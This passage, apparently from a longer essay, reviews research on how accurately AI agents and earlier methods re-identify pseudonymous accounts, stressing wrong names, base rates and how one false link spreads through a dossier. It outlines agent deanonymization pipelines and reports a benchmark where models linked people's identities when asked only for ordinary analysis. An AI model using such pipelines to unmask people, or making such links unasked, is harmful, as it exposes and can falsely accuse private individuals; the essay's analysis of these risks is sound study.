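By 2015, several research groups had reported high accuracy in matching people's accounts on different social networks. In *On the Reliability of Profile Matching Across Large Online Social Networks*, Goga, Loiseau and colleagues (2015) showed that much of this accuracy came from testing on small random samples. They used email addresses to find Twitter and Facebook profiles belonging to the same person, then tried to match 850 of these pairs from names, usernames, locations, photos and friends. When the only candidates for each Twitter profile were the 850 Facebook profiles in the sample, standard methods found over 90% of the matches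 at 95% precision.

Few people in a small sample share a name, so Goga and colleagues approximated the whole of Facebook by searching it for profiles with the same or a similar name to each Twitter user. This gave an average of 320 candidates per user. A naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies the evidence from each field as if the fields were independent, fell to 4.5% precision because it relied mostly on names. The best classifier, retrained with some of these lookalikes, kept its precision at 95% but found only 19% of the matches. Loosening its threshold to find 33% reduced precision to 0.02%, mainly because the classifier then accepted pairs with no friends in common.

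For 60% of the Twitter users, somebody else on Facebook had exactly the same name, which limits any method that uses names alone. About 77% of the true pairs had matching names, so for every 100 Twitter users, name matching would find about 77 right profiles and at least 60 wrong ones, a precision of at most 56%.

Goga and colleagues then added their own gap rule, which assumes that a person has at most one Facebook profile. The program compares the best candidate with the second-best and abstains when they are too close. This raised the share of matches found to 29%, still at 95% precision. When the researchers removed the true profiles, the program named someone for only 1% of users, and about half of those matches were another profile of the same person or an impersonator. This is better evidence for gap rules than the Netflix test, because the candidates included the people most likely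 to cause confusion. The drawback is that the program missed 71% of the matches.

Human workers did somewhat better. Goga and colleagues report that workers who saw a Twitter profile and the ten most similar Facebook profiles, and who could decline to answer, found 40% of the matches with 96% precision. When the right profile was always among the ten, they found 58%.

The results also depended on the choice of test subjects. For people who had publicly listed their other accounts on Google+, the best classifier found 50% of the matches rather than 19%, because they tend to fill in their profiles fully and consistently. Someone with a pseudonymous account is likely to leave profiles incomplete and inconsistent.

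Unlike the old classifiers, a current agent reads people's posts, which might contain clues that separate two people with the same name. But the number of namesakes is the same whatever the method, and any agent that collects material by searching for a name has to deal with them.

### Voters with the same name and birthday

Two records that share a full name and full date of birth can still belong to different people. In *One Person, One Vote*, Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) examined what happens when officials use such matches to look for people who voted twice in the 2012 US presidential election. Among the roughly 104 million votes left after excluding records with doubtful birth dates, 763,133 pairs shared a first name, last name and date of birth. They estimated that 97% of these pairs came from two different people.

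The large number of comparisons explains this result. A list of 104 million votes contains about 5.4 quadrillion possible pairs, so only about one pair in seven billion agreed on all three fields. Coincidences still far outnumbered double votes, which were even rarer. Even among 200 voters who share a full name and year of birth, there are 19,900 possible pairs, and about 55 of them will share a birthday by chance.

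To estimate the number of coincidences, Goel and colleagues had to allow for the fact that names and birthdates aren't independent. Women named June are more likely than others to have been born in June, and women named Josefina on 19 March, their name day. Poor records also create false agreements. About 14% of the votes in the original file belonged to people listed as born on the first day of a month, which officials sometimes enter when they don't know the real date.

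Two records can belong to the same person and still support a false accusation. A state representative in North Carolina appeared to have voted twice in 2004 because his mother had signed the poll book in South Carolina beside his old registration instead of her own. Both registrations were his, but he had voted only once. Goel and colleagues calculated that recording errors in 1.3% of registrations could explain all the apparent double votes in their national estimate.

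Goel and colleagues could check the result more directly with data from Crosscheck, a programme through which states compared their voter lists, because the data showed whether the last four digits of two voters' social security numbers matched. Among pairs of registrations where both numbers were known and both registrations had been used to vote, an estimated 99.5% belonged to different people. Indiana had told local officials that when registrations in two states shared a name and birth date, they should cancel the older one. Goel and colleagues estimated that for every double vote it prevented, such a policy would cancel more than 300 registrations that people had used to vote legitimately.

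### Do re-identification attacks usually succeed?

*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) covers 14 published attempts to identify people in data without names, including the Netflix attack. On average, the attempts correctly identified 26% of records overall and 34% in health data. However, many of the datasets were small, and the results varied so much that the 95% confidence intervals ran from 5% to 48% overall and from 0% to 74% for health data.

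Only two of the 14 datasets met an existing standard for removing identifying details. One held health data prepared under US rules that require removing names, full dates and most small geographic areas. The researchers who attacked it correctly identified 2 of 15,000 records, or 0.013%. El Emam and colleagues concluded that the published attacks show little about how well properly prepared data protect people.

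All four authors had a professional interest in the question, since they advised governments and companies on removing identifying details. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) added in *Correction* that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a company that the original statement of interests had left out. The wide intervals nevertheless fairly reflect a small and uneven set of studies, and they allow for higher success rates as well as lower ones.

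These percentages are the share of all records in a dataset that attackers correctly identified, so they are closer to recall than to precision and don't measure how often a name is wrong. An attacker who correctly identifies two of 15,000 people and abstains on the rest has a tiny success rate but has named nobody wrongly. The review is more useful on whether matches were confirmed. El Emam and colleagues give three reasons why even a perfect match on every field may be wrong: several people may fit, the records may contain mistakes, and the attacker's information may come from a different period. They therefore counted separately whether attackers had confirmed their matches, and found that in 3 of the 14 cases the attackers had not.

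### Estimating whether a match is right

Sceptics have argued that attackers can never be sure of a match in an incomplete dataset. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, illustrate the argument with an imaginary insurer that publishes, without names, the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 customers in California. An employer finds exactly one record that fits an employee, including his birth date, ZIP code and breast cancer diagnosis. The insurer replies that the record could belong to one of its 99,000 other customers.

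Rocher and colleagues answer that the chance of this is something one can estimate. They fit a statistical model to the published sample to learn how common each value is and how the values go together, such as sex and breast cancer. This avoids the error of treating related fields as independent. The model gives the probability *p* that a random person has a particular combination of values. In a population of *n* people, the chance that nobody else shares the combination is

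(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

A match can be right even when the combination isn't unique. If two other people share it, someone who picks one of the three at random still has a one in three chance. Averaging over the possible number of such people, Rocher and colleagues get the probability that a match is correct:

(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (np).

In the 1990s, Sweeney identified the hospital record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, by comparing hospital records with a voter list. A later analysis estimated that Weld's combination of sex, ZIP code and date of birth had a 58% chance of being unique, which gave the match a 77% chance of being right. If the record had also shown that he had five children, that chance would have been 99.8%. The match was correct, but the three fields alone did not justify certainty.

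The researchers tested the model by fitting it to 1% samples of populations for which they had the complete data. On average, 6.7% of the people it rated more than 95% likely to be unique were not unique. They also estimated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* describes a similar approach, in which researchers generate an artificial population from the published records, draw a sample from it and count how often a match between the sample and the artificial population is correct.

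This is a good answer to the claim that missing records make every match deniable. It is consistent with Goga and Goel's findings, because they used a few fields that many people share, whereas hardly anyone matches another person on 15 accurate attributes. Narayanan and Shmatikov make the same argument about records with hundreds or thousands of entries per person, and conclude that whoever releases such data should have to show that nobody can link it to individuals.

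An account with years of posts can supply dozens of traits, but it still differs from the rich datasets. Rocher and colleagues assume in their formulas that the recorded values are correct and the sample is representative of the population. An agent's traits are guesses, and some are wrong. The agent also has to guess u, because no census counts, for example, the people who could explain why a bridge bearing is late.

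The outcome can depend on those guesses. Ignoring the conflicting birth year, suppose the agent finds one more trait that Velmarsh shares with ebbtable's author. If her city and employer are independent clues, a likelihood ratio of 27 for the new trait would raise the probability that they are the same person from 42% to 95%. If half the firm's staff live in Saltmere, the trait would need a ratio of about 1,300 for the probability to reach 95%.

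## How often AI agents name the right person

The probability that Velmarsh wrote ebbtable's posts depended on several guessed numbers. Researchers can avoid such guesses by running an agent on accounts whose holders they already know and counting the right and wrong names it gives. Suitable accounts are hard to find, because researchers can't check the agent's answer when the holder has kept the pseudonym secret.

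Lermen and colleagues therefore started with people who hadn't hidden their identities. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose public profiles linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed anything that would lead straight to the user in a web search, such as names, usernames, personal websites and code repositories. It kept institutions, interests, local businesses and the names of colleagues. An agent then used the edited summary to search the open web for the person.

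The researchers ran the same kind of test on two small groups of Reddit users: 25 people who posted on academic forums under usernames that revealed their real names, and 36 people who had shared their LinkedIn addresses to get advice on their CVs. They also tested the agent on interviews with 33 scientists, from which the publisher had removed some identifying details.

| Test | Right name | Wrong name | No name | Share named correctly | Precision |
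|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 226 | 25 | 86 | 67% | 90% |
| Reddit academics | 13 | 5 | 7 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit career posters | 9 | 1 | 26 | 25% | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists | 9 | 2 | 22 | 27% | 82% |

The Hacker News counts add up to 337, so one account is missing. Nobody had published the right answers for the scientists, and the researchers judged those matches by hand.

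Only the Hacker News group is large enough to estimate precision closely, with a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 93%. In the career group, the agent gave only ten names, nine of them correct, so its true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Posts in that group often discussed software in general terms without mentioning an employer or a project, so the agent usually named nobody, which avoids wrong links.

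All three forum tests favoured the agent. Lermen and colleagues say that the edited Hacker News profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. A reader commented on their online summary that the test subjects weren't trying to stay anonymous. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn has no reason to hide where they work. Every forum user also had a known public identity, so there was always a correct match to find.

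### Searching a fixed pool

An agent that searches the open web gives one answer per account, so its results don't show how its errors would change if it were more cautious. To study this, Lermen and colleagues tested their four-stage pipeline on a fixed pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The pipeline started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account in the pool, which is the opposite direction from the ebbtable case.

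A model first summarises every profile and account as a short biography. Software then turns each biography into an *embedding*, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and retrieves the 100 accounts whose embeddings are closest to that of the LinkedIn profile. A cheap model picks the most likely match from the 100, or none. If it picks one, a more capable model compares that account with the profile and gives the match a confidence score. The researchers then apply a threshold to this score.

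The pipeline found 45.1% of the accounts when the threshold was set for 99% precision, and 54.2% when it was set for 90%. With embeddings alone, those figures fell to 4.4% and 26.3%, so most of the success at high precision came from having models compare the leading candidates.

A precision of 99% means about 445 right names and four or five wrong ones. The researchers chose the threshold using results for the same 987 people, whose accounts they already knew. An investigator who doesn't know who owns the accounts has no such results and can't tell which score gives 99% precision. The recall figure is also uncertain, because the paper's analysis of pool size gives 33.0% for the same pool and precision, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

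At 90% precision, recall fell only from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that recall would fall to 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million, but they haven't tested pools that large. These figures all apply to pools that contain the right account.

The amount of relevant text mattered more. In another test, the researchers split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users between the main film forum and several smaller ones, then tried to match the two parts using only opinions about films. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of the users who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more. When they instead split users' general comment histories by date, leaving out a year in between, the strongest version of the pipeline matched 67.3% of 5,000 users at 90% precision, from a pool of 10,000. But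 two halves of one account probably resemble each other more than a person's main account resembles one they deliberately keep separate.

Ko and colleagues reused the Netflix data. They drew pools of 1,000 subscribers and gave an agent a few of one subscriber's ratings, with some scores and dates altered. With two ratings, GPT-5 picked the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the method of Narayanan and Shmatikov. With eight ratings, both were right at least 98% of the time. Claude 4.5 averaged 53.3% with two ratings, and its results varied widely between samples.

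After inspecting failed runs, Ko and colleagues concluded that Claude 4.5 often left several plausible candidates unresolved, while GPT-5 used weaker clues to break ties. They count both unresolved answers and wrong names as failures, so their success rate doesn't show which model would wrongly name fewer people. Breaking ties helps when the right record is always in the pool, but it would tend to produce a wrong name if that record were missing.

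In InferLink, a benchmark by Ko and colleagues, each case contains two tables of ten records, with exactly one person in both. When the user asked for anyone who appeared in both tables, GPT-5 found the person in 80% to 90% of cases and Claude 4.5 in 85% to 100%, depending on the kind of clue. When the user asked only for an ordinary analysis, GPT-5 still made the link in up to 25% of cases and Claude 4.5 in 70% to 80%. The benchmark leaves out near-duplicate people, who would be the most likely source of wrong links.

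### When few accounts have a findable holder

All these tests set the match prior, π, at 100%. The precision formula given earlier shows what happens at lower values. The agent gives a right name for a share πT of all accounts. It gives a wrong one for a share πM, where the holder was findable, and for a share (1 − π)F, where the holder was not. Dividing the right names by all the names gives

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F).

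On Hacker News, the agent named the right person for 226 of 338 account holders (T = 66.9%) and a wrong person for 25 (M = 7.4%). The experiment can't measure F, the rate at which the agent names a wrong person when the right one can't be found, because all 338 holders were findable. One simple assumption is that F equals M.

That may be too favorable to the agent. When the right person can be found, the agent often names them, which leaves fewer cases where it could name the wrong person. In the 112 cases where it didn't find the right person, it named someone else 25 times, or 22%. Those cases may better indicate what it does when there is nobody to find. The table gives the precision under both assumptions. Lermen and colleagues did not publish these calculations.

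| Accounts with a findable holder | Precision if F is 7.4% | Precision if F is 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 82% | 69% |
| 10% | 47% | 24% |
| 1% | 8% | 3% |

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 accounts have a findable holder, and that the agent gives a wrong name for 7.4% of the rest (F = 7.4%). It would name about 67 of the 100 holders correctly and give a wrong name for 7. It would also give about 730 wrong names for the other 9,900 accounts, so about 11 out of 12 of its names would be wrong.

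Nobody knows the match prior for pseudonymous accounts in general, and it depends on which accounts are chosen. It could be high for software consultants who post about their own products and much lower for people who have complained about a bridge.

### Whether low error rates carry over to real accounts

Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may overstate how many people an agent would find in practice. But they argue that the rate of wrong names should carry over to real targets, because if an average user's account reveals less than their test subjects' accounts did, a well-calibrated system should abstain more often rather than guess wrongly more often.

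The career posters fit this argument, because the agent found far fewer of them than of the Hacker News users and gave only one wrong name. The Reddit academics don't fit it, because the agent gave wrong names for 5 of them (20%), compared with 7.4% on Hacker News. With only 25 academics, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 39%, so this is only weak evidence that the rate varies.

The argument also depends on the assumption that the system's confidence scores are well calibrated. They can be well calibrated for people who write openly but not for people who don't. Someone protecting a pseudonym may invent a job or move a story to another city, which the test subjects had no motive to do. If the false details happen to fit a real person, they raise the agent's confidence in a wrong name.

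A larger problem is that precision also depends on the number of right names. Even if the rates of wrong names carry over exactly, it doesn't follow that any guess the system returns is "likely to be correct—independent of the setting", as Lermen and colleagues conclude. Suppose the wrong-name rates M and F both stay at 7.4%, but the right-name rate T falls from 67% to 10% because real users reveal less. Precision then drops from 90% to 57% if every holder is findable, and is 40% if half of them are.

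### One findable account in 10,000

Lermen and colleagues report that even if only one account in 10,000 has a match, their system finds at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision. This would mean that someone could search a huge number of accounts and trust most of the few names that came back.

To get this result, they added 5,000 Reddit users with no match in the pool to the 5,000 who had one. They measured T, M and F at each threshold, then used the formula to calculate precision for any match prior. This method is sound for moderate priors, but a calculation that is not in their paper shows that 5,000 unmatched users are too few for a prior of one in 10,000.

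With a prior of 0.0001 and a recall of 9%, the system correctly names nine users per million accounts. At 90% precision, it can give only one wrong name for every nine correct ones, so F can be at most about one in a million. A single wrong name among the 5,000 unmatched users would put F at one in 5,000, which is 200 times too high. The reported precision is therefore possible only at a threshold where the system gave no name for any of the 5,000.

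Zero errors in 5,000 attempts don't prove that the error rate is zero. By a standard rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit is three divided by the number of attempts, or 0.06%. If F were 0.06%, precision would be

0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.0006) ≈ 1.5%.

The experiment's results are therefore consistent with a precision of 90% or of about 1.5%. If F were 0.06%, even a system that found every match would have a precision of only 14%. To show that F is below one in a million, the researchers would need to test the system on about three million unmatched accounts and get no wrong names.

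This also explains why recall in their results levels off at about 9% as matches become rarer. Once the threshold is high enough that F is measured as zero, the last term of the formula disappears and π cancels out, so the calculated precision stays the same however rare matches become. Lermen and colleagues say their estimates vary a lot at small values of π, and give this as one reason for not running the analysis on their strongest system. But they also conjecture from the result that such attacks work where almost nobody is identifiable, and 5,000 unmatched users are too few to support that.

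### Interviews without an answer key

Some researchers have tested agents on people whose identities someone had tried to hide. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about using AI at work, including 125 with scientists. An AI system conducted the interviews, and Anthropic removed some identifying details before publishing them. The scientists in the first table came from this collection.

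In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) searched for the scientists' publications. A model found that 24 of the 125 scientists had discussed published work. An agent then looked for matching papers and theses and rated each candidate from "very low" to "very high". It gave a "very high" rating to matches for seven interviews. Li checked those matches by hand and accepted six. The project discussed in the seventh interview apparently hadn't been published yet, and the agent had found earlier papers by an overlapping group of authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

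Finding a paper doesn't always identify the interviewee. A thesis has one author, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates unless the interview reveals who did what. Li's manual check covered methods, results, timelines, team composition and technical wording, which would rule out most coincidental matches, but not necessarily a co-author who could have described the same project in much the same way.

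Ko and colleagues also reported six identifications from the scientists' interviews. They couldn't tell whether these were the same six as Li's, because neither study discloses names. The two teams could test accuracy with little effort by comparing names confidentially. If they had named different people for the same interview, at least one team would be wrong.

The success rates depend heavily on which interviews are counted. Li's six identifications are 25% of the 24 interviews that mentioned publications but 5% of all 125. The nine identifications that Lermen and colleagues accepted are 27% of the 33 interviews they tried and 7% of all 125. The lower percentages better indicate how exposed a typical interviewee was, at least to these agents.

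Ko and colleagues also tested their agent on two other kinds of real data. They selected 40 of the search histories that AOL released in 2006, choosing ones with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, and found public evidence supporting the agent's identification in 10 cases. The agent also identified one person from 30 ChatGPT conversations, which they could confirm because the conversations came from their own group of at most 12 users. They didn't report how many wrong names the agent gave, so these results show that such identifications are possible, but not what share of the agent's names were correct.

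In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) used an agent to search for the people behind all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews. The agent gave a high-confidence answer for 124 interviews. Of those answers, 61 named an individual, 3 pointed to businesses, and 60 pointed to the published collection itself. Running the agent again on those 60 interviews produced another 11 names.

Because answers changed from one run to the next, Wen and Li repeated the search up to four times. They kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three runs, with high confidence in at least two. Of the 72 interviews for which the agent had named someone, 42 passed and 30 had names too unstable to keep, which is a good reason not to rely on a single run. A less direct way of asking added one more match. Repetition can't catch every mistake, because the same model may choose the same wrong person each time.

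### Synthetic interviews with known answers

To measure accuracy properly, Wen and Li created interviews whose subjects they already knew. They found 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users invite questions, and collected facts about them from the web pages they linked to. A model then invented an interview with each person about using AI at work, hinting at those facts. The researchers removed all personal names and blocked search results from the forum. Readers couldn't tell the invented interviews from real ones, judging correctly 49.3% of the time.

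Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of model, reasoning effort and web search access. The best five named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. These figures are somewhat generous because a response counted as correct if any name in it was right.

The scoring program was also too lenient about spelling. It accepted any name that scored at least 0.80 on a standard measure of similarity. "David Miller" and "David Jones" score 0.84, so a guess with the wrong surname could count as correct. Wrong guesses probably don't often share the right person's first name, so the effect on the totals should be small.

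In six of the configurations with web search, 18% to 45% of all the names were right. When Wen and Li kept only the names that a model marked as "high" or "very high" confidence, that share rose to between 89% and 97%. An operator who wanted fewer wrong links could apply this filter with almost no extra effort, although the confidence labels were more reliable in some models than in others.

Part of the improvement comes from dropping runners-up. DeepSeek-V4 Flash gave 2,087 names for 822 interviews, so its precision couldn't have been higher than 39% even if every list had included the right person. Filtering also left fewer interviews with an answer, and Kimi K3's high-confidence names covered 39.4% of them. Everyone in the test had described themselves publicly online, so the filtered precision applies only when the person can be found online. Wen and Li didn't measure how often a model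 confidently names someone when the right person can't be found.

Accuracy also varied with occupation. Across all configurations, 90% of the high-confidence names were right for professors and 48% for actors. The models correctly named an average of 51% of professors with high confidence, compared with 6% of actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's university, field and publications together point to one person, while many actors share the same credits. The actors' interviews also contained a smaller share of the facts collected about them, so the gap may partly reflect how easily the model could work those facts into a conversation about AI.

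An overall precision figure can therefore be misleading for a particular name. In the ebbtable case, Velmarsh is about as easy to find on the web as a professor, but the deckhand is harder to find.

Most failures occurred because the agent never found the right person. Even the best configuration retrieved a page naming that person for only 53.3% of the interviews. When such a page appeared in the results, the models gave the right name 91.2% of the time. When they failed to give the right name despite having it in their results, they named a specific wrong person in 81.6% of cases.

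With web search switched off, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still named the right person in 15% to 28% of the interviews, from what they had learned in training. Many of the test subjects were journalists, film-makers, company founders and others with a public profile, who may appear in the models' training data. This is another reason to be cautious about applying the results to ordinary account holders.

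Accuracy figures also become outdated quickly. On 143 interviews that at least one configuration had solved, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, named the right person 42.0% of the time with web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, did so 95.1% of the time at its highest reasoning effort.

### Claims checked against Google's records

A much larger test on real data produced far lower precision. The European Commission requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymised search data with rival search engines. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tried to find the searches of 98,501 named people in a sample of this data. Many of these people had spoken at conferences or taken part in other public events.

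The team used AI models to build profiles of these people from public sources, then had Google's model Gemini look for searches that matched the profiles. For example, someone visiting another region for a conference might look up the library opening hours in their home town. Gemini could search the data by place, language and date, but the data contained no user names and at most three search records per group.

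The team submitted 1,972 claimed matches, and Google compared them with the accounts that had made the searches. Google found that 93 were right, 1,118 were wrong and 761 were unclear, often because the user hadn't been signed in. d'Entremont and colleagues put precision at 5.7%. It would be 4.7% if all the unclear claims were wrong and 7.7% if they were excluded. These figures are based on lenient scoring, since a claim could include several groups of searches and counted as right even if only one group belonged to the named person.

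When a team member reviewed Gemini's matches before submission, 11.3% of the submitted claims were right, compared with 5.2% without a final review. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two sets of targets differed and the reviewed set included only 16 right claims. People working without AI have also made many wrong claims. d'Entremont and colleagues cite a test of UK census data in which staff made 81 identifications, mostly of family and friends, and got 40 right.

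The precision is low because the team made a correct claim for only 0.094% of its targets. It made a wrong claim for about 1.1%, far below the 7.4% on Hacker News. Most of the targets had probably used Google during the period, but few are likely to have made searches that pointed only to them.

Search records reveal much less than years of forum posts, and the Commission had specified how Alphabet must anonymise the records. Agents should therefore name the right person more often when a pseudonymous account has years of posts. Alphabet, which has a commercial interest in the rules for sharing its data, funded the study and checked the matches, although d'Entremont and colleagues say it had no part in designing the study or choosing the attack methods.

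The 5.7% applies to searches that begin with a named person. The team also worked in the other direction, as in the ebbtable case, starting from 24 groups of searches and trying to name whoever had made them. They found two suspected matches, but Google checked claims only in batches of at least ten, so nobody found out whether either was right.

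## How one wrong link spreads through a dossier

Most accuracy tests score a single answer, the name the agent gives. A dossier contains dozens of claims, and many depend on the same few links, so one wrong link can make much of the file wrong. Agents also tend to make their decisive mistakes early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to their origins. The median error entered 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was another 67% of the run, during which the agents could build on the mistake.

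### Chains of links

An agent may need several links to get from an account to a person. Suppose it links the account ebbtable to an account on a photography site, the photography account to a member of a sailing forum, and the forum member to Nora Velmarsh. If each link has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. With six such links, it would be about 53%.

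Claims further along the chain are less certain. There is a 90% chance that the photographs belong to ebbtable's author, an 81% chance that the forum posts do, and a 73% chance that the author works for Velmarsh's employer. If a file lists these claims side by side without their probabilities, readers can't see the difference.

Errors are often not independent, because the links share a clue. All three might depend on the habit of noting the water level at the harbour wall. Suppose that clue has a 95% chance of being sound, and that when it is, each link is right 94.7% of the time. Each link alone still has a 90% chance of being right, but the chance that all three are right is now 81%. That figure would be 90% if the links were always right or wrong together, and 70%, the lowest possible, if no two were ever wrong at once.

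A shared clue can therefore make the chain more reliable than multiplying the probabilities suggests, but only if the 90% estimate is accurate. The agent based that estimate partly on the shared clue, so if half of Saltmere's anglers also note the water level, all three links are weaker than the agent estimated. The accounts will still resemble one another, and a reader may mistake one repeated habit for independent confirmation.

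### Merged people

Dossiers usually treat linked accounts as a group. If accounts A and B belong to the same person, and so do B and C, then A and C must too. This reasoning is valid, but it multiplies errors. Suppose an agent correctly groups five of the deckhand's accounts and five of Velmarsh's, then makes one false link between the groups. The dossier now matches each of the deckhand's five accounts with each of Velmarsh's five, which makes 25 false pairs.

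The agent needed only nine links to build this merged group, four within each original group and one between them. Eight of the nine are right, so link precision is 89%. But the ten accounts form 45 pairs, and in only 20 of them do both accounts belong to the same person, so pair precision is 44%. If another false link brings in five accounts from a third person, the number of false pairs rises from 25 to 75.

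Databases of scientific papers sometimes combine many people into one author. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of "Y. Wang", who ranked as the most prolific scientific author of 2011, with 11 papers a day, because the records combined hundreds of people. *The myth of the academic superstar* (Harzing, 2026) found that Y Wang had 40 articles a day in the December 2025 edition of Essential Science Indicators, a ranking of highly cited researchers. Harzing's earlier research had traced this supposed author to more than 500 universities in nearly 100 countries. Full first names didn't solve the problem, since "Yang Wang" appeared in neurosurgery, urology, mechanical engineering and other departments at Fudan University alone.

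A record that merges two or three people can easily look plausible, unlike one that credits a single author with 40 articles a day. When Harzing looked only at economics and business, the listed researchers averaged a plausible five papers a year, although the top 100 still averaged 34. A file that combines an engineer's career with a deckhand's posts also describes a believable person.

The rule for merging records matters. One research team wrote a program to distinguish between people with the same name in 65,241 Chinese physics papers. It attributes two papers under the same name to one person if they share a co-author, come from similar institutions, cover similar content or cite one another. Two annotators checked 80 pairs of papers. When the names were in Chinese characters, all the program's mergers in the sample were correct. When the names were in the Latin alphabet, where different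 Chinese names can have the same spelling, 95.3% of mergers were correct, so about one in 21 combined two people.

Those are good results, although the sample is small. They also depend on physics papers listing their authors' colleagues and institutions, information that pseudonymous accounts lack. Meeting one condition is enough for a merger, even if other details conflict. An agent that grouped accounts by a rule like this could merge two accounts because of a shared interest in tides, despite their different birth years.

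Credit bureaus face the same problem with mixed files, which put one person's debts in another person's credit history and have led to lawsuits. A typical case is a father and son who share a name and once shared an address. Lenders' records contain misspellings and old addresses, so a bureau that required exact matches would split many people's histories in two. Accepting partial matches prevents some of these splits but sometimes combines the files of people who share a name.

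A mixed file can then pick up more wrong records. Once the son's new address is in the father's file, the son's next loan matches that file on both name and address. A dossier can accumulate errors in the same way. After the agent adds Velmarsh's sailing club to its profile of ebbtable, any other account that mentions the club looks like a better match.

### True facts about the wrong person

*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long data-analysis tasks, uses the category *cascade errors* for steps that are reasonable in themselves but rely on an earlier wrong result. Compiling a dossier on Velmarsh is such a step. The agent may make no new mistake, yet nearly everything it adds is false of the account holder. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, describes the same effect when AI search tools confuse two people or companies.

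| Statement in the file | True of Velmarsh? | True of ebbtable's author? |
|---|---|---|
| Works for the engineering firm repairing the bridge | Yes | No |
| Gave a public talk on bridge bearings | Yes | No |
| Crews on a friend's sailing boat | Yes | No |
| Lives in or near Saltmere | Yes | Yes |

Checking these facts one by one doesn't reveal the false link. A careful reader will find that the firm's staff page, the conference programme and the sailing club's website all match the file. If the file has 40 true facts about Velmarsh and one false link, 98% of its statements are correct, which is close to the precision Casoria and Romano reported for facts taken from people's own pages. A dossier on the wrong person could score just as well, because this kind of check doesn't test whether the pages belong to the account holder.

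Facts that are true of the account, such as the accusation about the cracks, also become false when the file applies them to Velmarsh. Combining the two records can even produce a claim that neither contains. Because Velmarsh works for the firm repairing the bridge, a reader could conclude that she leaked her employer's confidential information.

To test the link, a reader has to set aside everything the agent learned only by assuming the link was correct, then weigh the remaining evidence for and against a match between the posts and Velmarsh's public record. Of the 40 facts in this file, perhaps only three make a match more probable: her city, her employer and her hobby.

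### Searches that follow the guess

At first, the agent searches for an unknown person who writes about tides and bridge repairs in Saltmere. Once it has a candidate, it searches for "Nora Velmarsh" and gets results about her or a namesake, which are very unlikely to include anything about the deckhand. Some results will also fit ebbtable, since almost any engineer with a long public record in a port city has some connection with boats. The agent may count this as confirmation, although it would have found something similar for many of her colleagues.

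Xiao and Yu (2026) tested a related effect in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They asked models questions about invented people, such as who had written a set of tables, and let them search a small collection of documents, some supporting the right answer and others a wrong one. In some runs, the user suggested the wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. The table shows the change in results, in percentage points, from runs without a suggestion.

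| Model | Correct answers | Runs that retrieved contrary evidence | Runs that opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | −41.0 | −42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

The two GPT models lost accuracy after receiving a wrong suggestion, mainly because their searches missed the evidence against it. Qwen3-Next usually found that evidence but often didn't open it. MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually did open it and still gave more wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

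Part of the effect may come from the search tool, which matched keywords, so a query containing the wrong name tended to return documents containing it, whether or not the model favoured that name. Models may also have deferred to the user. The effects were smaller and less consistent when Xiao and Yu asked the models to state their own hypothesis before searching. The port manager would therefore take a bigger risk by asking "Is this Nora Velmarsh?" than by asking who runs the account.

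The order of search results also mattered. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu swapped the positions of two documents on the first page of results. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, nine of the ten models chose that answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in full without searching, the researchers detected an effect of order in only one model. In a web search, Velmarsh's conference page would probably rank above any page that mentions the deckhand.

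*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) distinguishes between what all the available documents support and what the documents opened during an agent's search support. In a test with a public research agent, a method for estimating what the full set supports had 60.1% less error than simply averaging the opened documents. Even a dossier with 30 sources may therefore be a poor guide to what a fair search would have found.

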